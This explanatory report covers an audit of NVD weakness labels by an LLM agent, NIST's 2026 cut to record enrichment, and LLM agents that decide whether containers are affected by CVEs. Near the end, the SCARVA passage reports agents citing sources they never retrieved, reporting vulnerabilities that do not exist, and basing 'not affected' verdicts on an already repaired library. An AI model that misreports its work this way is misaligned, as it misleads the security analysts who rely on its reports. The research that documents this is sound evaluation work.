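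2. For each CVE record, an agent collects the description, the advisory, the fixing commit and the affected code. It can search the web and run CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of flaw. It then fills in the same form for this vulnerability.
3. A second agent looks for the CWE entry that fits best. For each field, it selects the group closest to the vulnerability and sometimes a runner-up. Only entries that belong to a selected group in every field remain. The agent scores each of these from 0 to 100, judging the cause of the flaw rather than its consequences. If the result is uncertain, it sends the first agent back with specific questions, for at most three rounds in total.
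4. If the answer differs from the NVD's label, another language model, the arbitrator, compares both labels with the evidence. It decides whether the disagreement is defensible, the NVD's label is wrong, or CWEAgent is.

The two agents use OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the arbitrator is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using models from different companies makes it less likely that the arbitrator shares the agents' mistakes.

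The audit may still be partly circular, because both companies' models could have seen NVD records in their general training. Nong and colleagues gave the tool CVE records as they stood before anyone had assigned a label, along with archived copies of web pages where they could find them. This keeps the label out of the tool's input, but a model could still reproduce it from its training. If the model reproduced a wrong label, the audit would count an exact match, and neither the arbitrator nor a person would check the record.

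### What the audit found

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Labels overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| Evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| NVD's label right, CWEAgent wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The last row contains CWEAgent's errors, so it is not evidence against the NVD. The two middle categories, which total 31.37%, contain cases where both labels are reasonable. Two labels overlap when, for instance, one is a broader version of the other. A defensible alternative may describe the result of a flaw while the other label describes its cause.

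The exact-match rate is low partly because CWEAgent can choose only from the entries that MITRE allows as labels. Of the records, 2,536 (16%) have a label that MITRE discourages or prohibits, so they can never match. Without them, the rate would be about 59%. Discouraged and prohibited labels are usually too vague to be wrong, but they also give an agent little information about what to look for. CWE-20, Improper Input Validation, is one of the most common.

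Two of the researchers then checked all 564 contradicted labels against the fixes, advisories and descriptions. They confirmed that 434 were wrong (2.8% of the records) and judged the other 130 defensible. Nong and colleagues sent the confirmed errors to the NVD, which acknowledged receiving them.

MITRE's own review suggests that imprecise labels are also common outside this sample. For its 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE used software to flag 9,468 of 39,080 recent records (24%) for review (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025). The software flagged labels that were too abstract, were often misused, or did not fit keywords in the description. CNAs responded on only 26% of the flagged records, confirming some labels and correcting others, so the 24% is not an error rate.

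### How reliable is the auditor?

Nong and colleagues tested CWEAgent on 100 records whose NVD labels two of them had agreed were correct. CWEAgent, which uses GPT-5.4-mini to gather evidence and compare it with the weakness definitions step by step, gave the same label for 85 records, or 92 if defensible alternatives count. GPT-5.4-mini matched 46 when it answered from a single prompt without tools, and the larger Claude 4.6 Opus matched 74. CWEAgent cost $0.07 per record, compared with $0.17 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

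The test was easier than the audit because the researchers had left out every record with an inaccurate, ambiguous or contested label. Its 100 records also cover only 38 types of weakness. A community project to build a test set for this task requires at least every type that appears on a published CVE record, or about 400 to 500 types, according to CWE-CVE-Benchmark's *CVE-CWE Root Cause Mapping Dataset Requirements*. CWEAgent does poorly on some types. In the audit, it was wrong and the NVD was right on 51% of the 201 records about authorization errors, in which a program fails to check properly what a user is allowed to do.

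Even if every NVD label were the best one available, a tool with 85% accuracy would match only 85% of them. The 49.70% figure therefore reflects the tool's errors as well as the database's.

The researchers tested the arbitrator separately on 100 cases. Half were labels that the NVD had later revised and the researchers had confirmed were wrong. The other half were disagreements from the audit in which the NVD was right. The arbitrator judged 90 cases correctly. It flagged 43 labels as contradicted by the evidence, and 42 of those were wrong, a precision of 98%. In the full audit, however, people confirmed only 434 of 564 flags, a precision of 77%.

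Most of that drop is expected when wrong labels are scarcer. In the test, the arbitrator wrongly flagged one (2%) of the 50 correct labels. In the audit, it examined 7,824 disagreements. If it caught 84% of the wrong labels, as it did in the test, these disagreements contained about 517 wrong labels and 7,307 acceptable ones. Wrongly flagging 2% of the acceptable ones would produce about 146 false flags, and the researchers found 130. A rate based on a single error in 50 cases is very uncertain, so the close agreement is partly luck. But the calculation still shows why people need to check the verdicts of an arbitrator that looks almost perfect on a balanced test.

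The same calculation suggests that the arbitrator missed about 80 wrong labels, which would raise the share of wrong labels from 2.8% to about 3.3%. The order of the checks in its published instructions may be one reason. The arbitrator first checks whether the two labels overlap, then whether CWEAgent's label is well supported, and finally whether the evidence contradicts the NVD's label. If CWEAgent is right and the NVD is wrong, the arbitrator can stop at the second check and count the disagreement as defensible. It missed eight wrong labels in the test, and it accepted at least seven of them either in this way or because it judged that the two labels overlapped.

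The audit's findings also may not apply to the NVD as a whole, because the sample includes only open-source vulnerabilities with a public fix on GitHub, and few NVD records link to such a fix. Labels on the other records could be better or worse. For many of those records, particularly the ones for commercial software, nobody outside the supplier could repeat this kind of check.

### Six ways to get a label wrong

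Nong and colleagues sorted the 434 confirmed errors by how the label on the record differs from the one the evidence supports. Here are the six patterns, with one of their examples for each:

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | CVE-2026-26014: information exposure (CWE-200) instead of nonce reuse (CWE-323) |
| Wrong type within the right family | 21.3% | CVE-2022-1160: out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) instead of out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) |
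| Wrong target of injected input | 19.5% | CVE-2026-28211: injection into a data query (CWE-943) instead of text that Python runs as code (CWE-95) |
| Confused kinds of access control | 15.3% | CVE-2024-25618: missing authentication (CWE-306) instead of faulty authentication (CWE-287) |
| Discouraged label of the wrong kind | 10.3% | CVE-2023-0565: "business logic errors" (CWE-840) instead of a missing check on input (CWE-1287) |
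| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | CVE-2024-25639: command injection (CWE-77) beside two correct labels |

Another 3.9% involve file and path handling and fit none of the six. The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

In many of these cases the label fits the description, and only the code shows that it is wrong. For example, the description of CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, mentions only a "heap buffer overflow", which could mean reading or writing outside a block of memory. The output of a memory-checking tool shows that the program was reading, and the fix prevents it from reading past the end of a copied line. Someone with only the record could easily have chosen the label for writing.

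A list of common corrections would repair few records, because the 434 errors comprise 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and almost all of the pairs occur only once. The pair that recurs comes from confusing writing with reading. In 80.5% of the cases, the wrong and right labels belong to different families of weaknesses, so an agent that trusted the record would probably look for the wrong kind of flaw.

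Both CNAs and NIST introduce errors. For CVE-2024-25618, the CNA chose the right label and NIST added a wrong one. CVE-2024-42477 had a correct label, out-of-bounds read, when it was published on 12 August 2024. Three days later, during enrichment, NIST added a second label, for a memory leak, that the evidence does not support. Nong and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not say how many of the 434 errors came from each source.

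### Which labels deserve more trust

Labels are no more reliable on records with high severity scores. They matched exactly on 49.09% of critical records and 50.30% of medium ones, and the evidence contradicted 3.45% of labels on critical records and 3.67% on medium ones. Labels on records with a published demonstration of an attack were no more reliable either, with 9 of 241 (3.7%) contradicted by the evidence. The sample contained only 39 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, too few to support a conclusion about them.

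The type of weakness matters more. The evidence contradicted only 1.5% of the labels for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. It contradicted 6.1% of the labels for CWE-787, the weakness type assigned to the FreeType record, and 11.9% of those for heap-based buffer overflow.

Nong and colleagues consider the issuing CNA the best indicator of label quality. This matters more now that CNAs supply more of the labels themselves, with 67% of the records behind MITRE's 2025 ranking labeled this way, up from 53% the year before (MITRE, 2025). In the audit, labels matched exactly in 45.85% of GitHub's 7,599 records, 39.20% of Red Hat's, and 83.54% of those from Wordfence, a security company for WordPress websites. The rates for the 15 CNAs listed in the paper span 44 percentage points, although its text gives the range as about 70.

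Part of this difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws each CNA handles. Flaws in WordPress plugins are often cross-site scripting, and labels for that weakness match 89% of the time across all CNAs. Nong and colleagues explain differences between projects and programming languages this way, but they don't report adjusting for it when they compare CNAs. The evidence contradicted none of Wordfence's labels, but Wordfence had only 79 records, and an average CNA would have had just three contradicted labels in a sample that size. Trusting a label because of its CNA is therefore riskier than the raw percentages suggest.

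The audit's evidence for a decline over time is weak. Nong and colleagues report that the share of contradicted labels rose from 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% in 2021 to 2026. Their yearly figures show an increase that happened all at once:

| Year of publication | Records | Contradicted labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 1,642 | 27 | 1.6% |
| 2019–2020 | 1,678 | 71 | 4.2% |
| 2021–2023 | 5,718 | 238 | 4.2% |
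| 2024–2026 | 6,518 | 228 | 3.5% |

The yearly share peaked at 6.06% in 2019 and has since fallen slightly, even though the number of records has grown. These figures count the arbitrator's flags before manual review, which rejected almost a quarter of them.

As further evidence of decline, the paper cites a growing share of labels that are neither exact nor defensible. But the percentages it gives are CWEAgent's own error rates, which rose from 12.95% on records from 2017 to 18.68% on records from 2026. One possible reason for the rise is that GPT-5.4-mini's training data ends in August 2025, so it includes nothing about vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. However, the tool also did badly on records from 2023, so the training cutoff is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

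### Scoring agents against NVD labels

Researchers often test an agent by comparing its labels with the NVD's. An agent that always chose the most precise correct label could match the NVD on at most 84% of the audited records, because the other 16% carry labels that MITRE advises against. If CWEAgent's label was the better one in every overlapping or alternative case, the limit would be 65% or lower. An agent that reproduced the NVD's labeling patterns could therefore score higher than one that correctly identified every flaw.

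The rule for counting a correct answer can affect a score more than the choice of model. In the audit, CWEAgent scores 50% if only exact matches count and 81% if defensible alternatives also count. Excluding records whose NVD label contradicts the evidence raises the second score to 84%. Mosievskiy's *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) cites scores of 72.0% for GPT-4 and 75.3% for a model from Cisco on matching CVE records to CWE entries. If the labels in such a test are about as reliable as those in the audit, a three-point gap does not show which model classifies vulnerabilities better.

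An agent with a database tool can open the CVE record and copy the label, as Favia's agent could. A fair test of labelling would therefore have to remove the label from everything the agent can look up, including other sites' copies of the record.

One remedy is to keep only records whose label several people or programs agree on. Nong and colleagues did this for their 100 test cases, and Mosievskiy reports 87.4% accuracy for a small model on a test set filtered for agreement. Such filtering removes many wrong labels, but also many of the difficult vulnerabilities that people most need help with.

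Another way to avoid noisy labels is to have experts label a small set. For the related task of matching vulnerabilities to attackers' techniques, *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) rejects labels derived automatically from CWE numbers as too noisy to learn from. It uses a small set of expert labels instead, and measures how well a language model agrees with the experts before considering the model for further labelling.

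A test could also accept several labels for the same flaw. This is now somewhat easier because version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, released in October 2026, can mark two entries as overlapping, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE describes such overlaps as uncommon. The audit found overlapping labels on a quarter of its records, but it used a wider definition that includes pairs in which one label is broader than the other. A test that relied only on MITRE's marking would therefore probably still count many reasonable answers as wrong.

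## NIST's decision to stop enriching every CVE record

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every record in the NVD with a weakness label, a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only priority records. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

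### What changed

The Hacker News (2026) lists three classes of vulnerability that now get priority:

- those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as defined by Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity, which includes software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data

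NIST aims to enrich newly catalogued exploited vulnerabilities within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). All other records still appear in the NVD, but are labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment", or "Not Scheduled" for short. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will schedule the work as resources allow.

NIST also does less work on priority records than before. It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. It used to reanalyse every enriched record that was later modified, but now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects its enrichment data. An agent may therefore find enrichment that is older than the rest of the record.

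NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities. One of the mislabelled records in the audit was CVE-2026-28211, a flaw that lets a malicious log file run an attacker's code. Nong and colleagues note that nobody has revisited the label because the record is not scheduled for enrichment.

### The size and causes of the backlog

NIST moved all backlogged records published before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled" but did not say in its announcement how many there were. The most detailed figures come from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (26 May 2026). Its backlog figures count records awaiting or undergoing analysis, whereas its forecast of 60,000 covers all vulnerabilities reported in 2026.

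| Figure | What it counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Backlog at the start of June 2024 | Office of Inspector General, May 2026 |
| Over 27,000 | Backlog at the end of 2025 | Office of Inspector General, May 2026 |
| Nearly 42,000 | Records NIST enriched in 2025 | NIST, April 2026 |
| 48,150 | CVE records published in 2025 | CVE.ICU, November 2026 |
| Over 60,000 | Forecast of vulnerabilities reported in 2026 | Office of Inspector General, May 2026 |
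| 97,664 | CVE records published in 2026 by 14 November | CVE.ICU, November 2026 |

NIST relies on contractors to enrich CVE records, and the backlog began when their contract ran out in February 2024 and enrichment almost stopped. The contract was reserved for small businesses, but a larger company had bought NIST's contractor in January 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor could not take part in the renewal. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new analysts did not finish training until November. CISA had also stopped its financial support, which had covered about half of the NVD's budget in fiscal year 2023.

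NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Office of Inspector General calculated that this required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. NIST also had no strategic plan for the database and did not always enrich the most urgent records quickly. Of 226 vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited between February 2024 and December 2025, NIST failed to enrich 34% within one weekday. The inspectors chose that time limit themselves, but it is close to the target NIST has now adopted.

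### How much of the rise is due to AI

In their reply to the inspectors, NIST's lawyers objected that the report failed to mention AI. They wrote that the contract had lapsed just as AI was becoming widely used and people were discovering vulnerabilities much faster. Their evidence was the timing and the 263% rise, which began in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They gave no count of vulnerabilities found with AI.

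In April 2024, a notice on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page attributed the backlog to the growing amount of software and a change in support between agencies. Neither that notice nor the April 2026 announcement mentions AI. The near-stoppage of work in February 2024 is enough to explain how the backlog began, whatever AI contributed later.

The case that AI caused the increase is stronger for 2026, when the number of records doubled in less than a year. Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of that volume to AI, which is plausible. But a CVE record does not have to state how someone found the flaw, so the records do not show how many submissions involved AI.

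### The policy in late 2026

NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations, which include a strategic plan and coordination with CISA, and told them it was exploring automated severity scoring. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The request also covered risk assessment and the development of fixes (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). Comments were due by 13 October, according to a post on a security company's blog (todb, 2026, *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*). The April criteria were still in force that month.

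In September, CISA set out its own framework for better CVE data, which *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a response to rising volumes. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA's paper did not address software identifiers, the standard names that let a program match a record to an installed product.

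### What an agent can use instead

The list of affected products is the hardest field to replace. It takes analysts more time than any other part of enrichment, and CISA stopped producing such lists in December 2024, partly for that reason. NIST is now the only government source. Without the list, a scanner that matches standard product names may report nothing, just as it would for a safe product. An agent can read the CNA's own entry for affected products, the supplier's advisory, a Linux distribution's tracker or the fixing commit, but it then has to reconcile different names and version numbers.

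Severity scores are easier to find elsewhere. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records included scores, and CISA adds scores to records that lack them. The NVD displays each of these scores with its source. An agent can also look up CISA's separate assessment of whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

The Office of Inspector General and NIST disagree about whether NIST's own score was worth having. The Office had three of its cybersecurity specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, with two specialists judging each one. The pairs gave identical answers to all the scoring questions for only 8 (12%). The Office concluded that scores depend on who does the work, and that NIST's time would be better spent elsewhere when a score already exists. NIST argued that if scorers differ this much, users need one trained team that applies the same method to every supplier. The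 test did not include NIST's analysts, who train for several months and check each other's scores, so it did not measure how consistent they are.

The CNA or CISA may also supply a weakness label. If neither does, an agent with access to the code can still investigate the flaw. PatchHolmes, for example, found fixes just as well from the short description as from the full NVD report.

Treating a missing score as a low one would be a more serious mistake. "Lowest Priority" describes a record's place in NIST's queue, and NIST warns that vulnerabilities with this label may have a significant impact on the systems they affect.

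### Predicting the missing fields

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, tested how well small models can use a CVE record's description alone to predict its CWE label and the eight metrics that determine its CVSS severity score. They trained and tuned the models on 50,545 records from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on 36,325 from 2024.

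The language model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on the NVD records for two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. They compared it with a much simpler program, a logistic regression based only on the words and word pairs in the description, with more weight given to rare ones. Tuning and testing all the simpler programs took nine minutes.

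| System | Severity level correct | CWE label correct | All eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "medium" | 48.6% | – | – |
| Word-based program | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, further trained | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, as released (2,000 records) | 20.8% | 25.7% | 2.4% |

The figure for always answering "medium" is the share of medium records in the test. The trained language model beats the word-based program by only three to five percentage points, so the description's vocabulary alone is enough to recover most of what the model does. Without the extra training, Phi does worse than a program that ignores the description. One reason is that the score it wrote followed from its own eight answers in only 3.4% of cases. This is weak evidence about current large models, since Phi is small and its original training data ends in October 2023.

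The trained model got all eight answers right on 63.9% of a sample of 1,000 held-out records from 2022 and 2023, but on only 48.8% of records from 2024. CVE descriptions often repeat earlier ones almost word for word, so a test on records from the training years is easier. Dixit and colleagues therefore do not compare their results with an earlier model's severity accuracy of over 82%, because that model's training data included records from 2024.

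The trained model also overstates severity. It rated 7,568 test records as critical, compared with NIST's 4,800. It found 77% of the records NIST rated critical, but only 49% of its critical ratings matched NIST's. For example, CVE-2024-0003 lets a "malicious user" create a privileged account on a storage system through a remote administrative service. NIST scored it 7.2 because the attacker must already have high privileges. The model predicted that the attacker needs none, got the other seven answers right, and produced a score of 9.8. When the model got exactly one answer wrong, it was the one about privileges 38% of the time.

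The model was less accurate on short descriptions, which most need enrichment. It chose the correct severity level for 62% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% of the longer half.

The word-based program found 73% of critical records when it predicted the eight answers and calculated the score from them, compared with 51% when it predicted the severity level directly. Dixit and colleagues describe this as a gain "with no additional cost", by which they mean no extra computing. But precision on critical records fell from 52% to 45%, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

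The test counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with NIST's. The model matched all of NIST's answers on a record four times as often as the inspectors' specialists matched each other's. The two tests used different records, but the gap suggests that the model has learned NIST's scoring habits as well as something about severity. Its labels are similarly limited, because about 3% of the NVD's labels are wrong and many more are imprecise. Future models may also have less suitable training data, because NIST now concentrates on priority records and the predictions are needed for the others.

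### How much work automation could save

Nong and colleagues estimated how quickly their own tool, CWEAgent, could work through the missing weakness labels. In their timings, three people with security knowledge took about 251 seconds per record, and CWEAgent took 61.7 seconds. They then simulated one person and one copy of the program, each working 160 hours a month. The backlog started at 27,000 records, and each month they added new records and subtracted completed ones.

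At those speeds, the person labels about 2,300 records a month and CWEAgent labels about 9,300. The simulation assumes 3,500 new records a month, so the person's backlog grows by 1,200 a month, while CWEAgent clears its backlog in the fifth month.

NIST enriched 3,500 records a month in 2025, but about 9,400 arrived each month in 2026 up to mid-November. At that rate, one copy of CWEAgent running 160 hours a month would fall slightly short, though this is easy to fix by running it all day or in many copies. The tool's need for evidence is a harder problem, since Nong and colleagues tested it only on open-source vulnerabilities with a public fix.

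Labelling is also a small part of enrichment. The Office of Inspector General estimated that severity scores and product lists took up 80% of enrichment time, so even if labelling had taken no time, NIST's output in 2025 could have risen by at most a quarter, to about 52,500 records. That would have covered that year's new records, but only about half of those published by mid-November 2026. Automating the product lists would save much more time, but neither study attempted it.

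### Predictions that look like checked data

If a model fills these gaps, users may mistake its guesses for an analyst's findings. NIST had a similar worry about CISA's data, and until March 2025 it was unwilling to use that data to complete its own records because the work would have appeared to be an NVD analyst's. The inspectors criticised the delay, noting that both agencies had access to the same public information. Their argument is weaker for a model that has read only the description. The NVD can now show the source of each field, but other websites copy its data and may drop the source or fail to update it.

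Human review is the usual safeguard proposed for model suggestions. Nong and colleagues leave the final label to a human analyst, and Dixit and colleagues advise checking any record with a predicted score of 9.8 before prioritizing it. Checking only the records with high predicted scores would catch many exaggerated scores but miss the critical flaws that the model underrates. In the 2024 test, reviewing every record that the model rated critical would have meant checking 21% of the year's records, and would have missed about 1,100 of the 4,800 critical vulnerabilities.

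## NVIDIA's container agent: deciding whether a product is affected

Even a complete and correct CVE record doesn't show whether the flaw matters in a particular product. In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA published an agent that decides this for software containers, which package an application with the libraries it needs to run. The agent agreed with human analysts in about three-quarters of cases, and in most of its errors it dismissed a real vulnerability.

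### Matching versions and stating the result

A scanner usually starts with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. The scanner compares this list with vulnerability databases and raises an alert for every match.

Many of these matches pose no danger. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker also needs a way to get input to the vulnerable code, and the program must be in a state that triggers the flaw. Its example is the database MongoDB 8.2.6, which includes an old version of the compression library Brotli with a known flaw, CVE-2020-36846. A scanner would raise an alert, but MongoDB's default settings do not use Brotli for network messages, so attackers cannot reach the flaw.

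A supplier can publish such a conclusion in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. Each VEX statement names a product, a vulnerability and a status. The possible statuses include "not affected", "affected" and "fixed", according to SBOM Know-How's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*. A "not affected" statement can also give a reason. PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard* lists the five that CISA recommends:

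- The product does not contain the component.
- It contains the component without the vulnerable code, for example because the compiler removed it.
- The vulnerable code never runs.
- An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.
- The product already has protection against the attack.

The reason shows what could make the statement false later. For instance, an administrator who turned on Brotli in MongoDB would have to check again whether the flaw applies.

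Customers cannot count on finding a VEX statement. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes publishing one as a business decision for most suppliers. Some companies, such as Cisco, publish them, but *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports finding no real SBOM with VEX data embedded in CycloneDX, a common SBOM format. Without a statement from the supplier, the customer's own analysts have to investigate each alert.

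### How the 2024 system works

ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues, in *LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*, describe a system that takes a scanner's list of CVE records for a container and investigates each one in three stages:

1. A language model reads the CVE description and information about known attacks, then writes a checklist for this vulnerability.
2. An agent works through the checklist. It can look up a package in the SBOM, search the source code and the documentation, search the web, and compare version numbers.
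3. One model condenses the findings into a paragraph, and another assigns a VEX status. It chooses between "vulnerable" and ten reasons why the flaw is not exploitable.

One of these reasons is a missing dependency. NVIDIA gives the example of a vulnerable Java file in a container without a Java runtime, so the file cannot run.

The paper works through CVE-2021-41496, a buffer overflow in the Python library NumPy. According to the description, versions before 1.19 are affected, and an attacker can crash the program with a specially built array that contains negative values. The model wrote a checklist with four items:

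1. Find out which version of NumPy is installed.
2. Look for code that copies data without checking its size.
3. Check whether the application processes untrusted input.
4. Look for protections against buffer overflows.

For the first item, the agent looked up NumPy in the SBOM and found version 1.22.2. It then used the comparison tool, found that this version was outside the vulnerable range, and answered that the container was not vulnerable. If the range in the record is right, the other three checks are unnecessary. A short conventional program could have done the same, so the example shows little of what the language model adds. The model is more useful for items such as the third, which requires understanding what the application does.

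The researchers built the comparison tool because their models struggled to order version numbers. Version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10 because the second part, 9, is less than 10, but 1.9 is larger than 1.10 if they are read as decimals. A model that makes this mistake can clear a vulnerable package or flag a patched one. Ordinary code can do the comparison correctly every time.

The checklist stage multiplies the number of model calls. NVIDIA reports about 41 calls per CVE record, and says that running independent checks in parallel made the system 9.3 times as fast as running them one after another.

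### What the tests found

The first test used 45 CVE records from two containers. The researchers edited the scanner reports and package versions so that some alerts were true and others false. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral-8x22B. The two larger models were significantly better at telling true alerts from false ones. The smallest model often failed to call the comparison tool or could not read the version numbers.

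For the second test, the owners of a real container answered 96 checklist questions about 35 CVE records. All three models scored above 80% on whether their answers addressed the question. The 70-billion-parameter model did best overall, but only about 71% of its answers were supported by the material it had retrieved. Its wording agreed with the owners' answers 72% of the time on average. Similar wording is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" differ by one word.

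The full system, using the 70-billion-parameter model, agreed with the analysts on whether a flaw was exploitable in 75.7% of cases. It chose the same status as the analysts, including the reason, in 54.0% of cases. When it called a flaw exploitable, it was right 92.9% of the time. ZeMicheal and colleagues stress this last figure because it means analysts can start with the alerts the system confirms.

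The same percentages also reveal how many real vulnerabilities the system dismissed. They do not fit 35 cases, but they do fit 37, with these counts:

| | System: exploitable | System: not exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts: exploitable | 13 | 8 |
| Analysts: not exploitable | 1 | 15 |

By this reconstruction, eight of the nine errors were flaws that the analysts considered exploitable and the system did not, so its recall was 13 out of 21, or 62%. Of the 15 flaws that it correctly dismissed, it gave the same reason as the analysts for only seven.

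With so few cases, the results are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 87% for overall agreement and from about 41% to 79% for recall. All the cases come from one container, so the same packages and owners' judgements may have influenced many of them. The analysts often disagreed about the verdict or the reason. The test can show that the system makes serious errors, but not how often they would occur in other containers.

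### Why a wrong "not affected" costs more

If an agent wrongly reports that a product is affected, someone spends time investigating the alert or installing an unneeded update, but an investigation usually reveals the mistake. If the agent wrongly reports "not affected", the alert disappears and nobody has a reason to look again. The flaw stays open until someone finds the error by other means, possibly after an attack. A supplier that publishes the verdict as a VEX statement also passes the error on to its customers, whose own tools may then hide the alert.

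The software company Red Hat sells a product, based on NVIDIA's agent, that automates this last step. When the agent decides that a CVE record does not apply, it generates a VEX file, and another Red Hat program reads the file and silences the alert. Red Hat says the analysis comes with a justification that people can verify, but its description includes no human approval step before the alert is silenced, and no error rate.

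NVIDIA is more cautious about its own current version. In NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, last updated in April 2026, the company advises that a security analyst should vet all output. This version differs from the 2024 design in several ways:

- It examines the files in the container directly, so it does not depend on a possibly incomplete SBOM.
- Ordinary code first checks whether the package is present, which version it is, and whether the Linux distribution has copied the fix into an older version. The last check addresses the error that a simple version comparison would make with Debian's FreeType package.
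- If these checks do not settle the matter, a language model examines whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code.
- An incomplete analysis produces the status "unknown" instead of a guess.

Users can also choose a "relaxed" mode, in which the program is more likely to choose "code not reachable" or "requires configuration" in cases it might otherwise call vulnerable. This should reduce false alarms, but the program may also wrongly dismiss more vulnerabilities.

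### Newer models on more products

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger test of the same decision. The team, from Purdue University and Red Hat, collected 75 cases from 35 open-source projects in Go, Python and Java. Each case pairs a project with a CVE record for one of its dependencies. Five people with security experience labelled the cases, at about half an hour per case, and found that the project was affected in 22 cases and not affected in 53.

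The agents received only the CVE number and the project's code, and had to find everything else themselves. The table shows some of the results, with error counts calculated from the published rates. The figures for the three language models are averages over three runs.

| System | Accuracy | Affected projects missed (of 22) | False alarms (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not affected" | 70.7% | 22 | 0 |
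| OSV-Scanner, without a language model | 33.3% | 5 | 45 |
| Trivy, without a language model | 38.7% | 9 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 2.7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 6 | 2 |

The agents produced far fewer false alarms than the scanners. But GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the nine models tested, missed more affected projects than OSV-Scanner did. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate overall but missed fewer than half as many as GPT-5.5. It would be the better choice whenever a missed vulnerability is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm, and in practice the ratio is probably much higher. It was also cheaper to run, at $0.60 per case versus $1.08.

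Giving the right reason remained harder than giving the right verdict. GPT-5.5 chose the correct category in 78.2% of cases, counting "affected" as a category. Shi and colleagues reviewed five of its errors, in which it answered "requires configuration" but the label was "code not reachable", and found that both reasons were valid in four of them.

The labels are based on each project's documented or default settings, so an answer marked correct in the test could be wrong for a company that has changed those settings.

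*SCARVA*, published in November 2026, covers 54 cases in C and C++, where it is harder to trace which parts of a library a program uses. A third of the cases test whether agents invent a vulnerability in a library with none known. Barsch and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives each type of case equal weight. Guessing at random between "affected" and "not affected" would score about 0.5. Agents working alone scored between 0.556, for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.667, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

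These agents often erred in the opposite direction from NVIDIA's early system. They handled vulnerabilities that attackers could not exploit reasonably well, but when there was no known vulnerability, most hedged or reported one anyway. Barsch and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finding bugs.

The researchers also recorded every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every web request it made. Other agents, called judges, then compared its claims with this log and recommended improvements for another attempt. With four judges, Qwen's score rose to 0.819. The logs showed that some agents had cited sources they never retrieved. Others had examined a newer, already repaired version of the library, and a "not affected" verdict based on that version could be hard to tell from a correct one without the log.

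### AgenticVM and the 98% reduction

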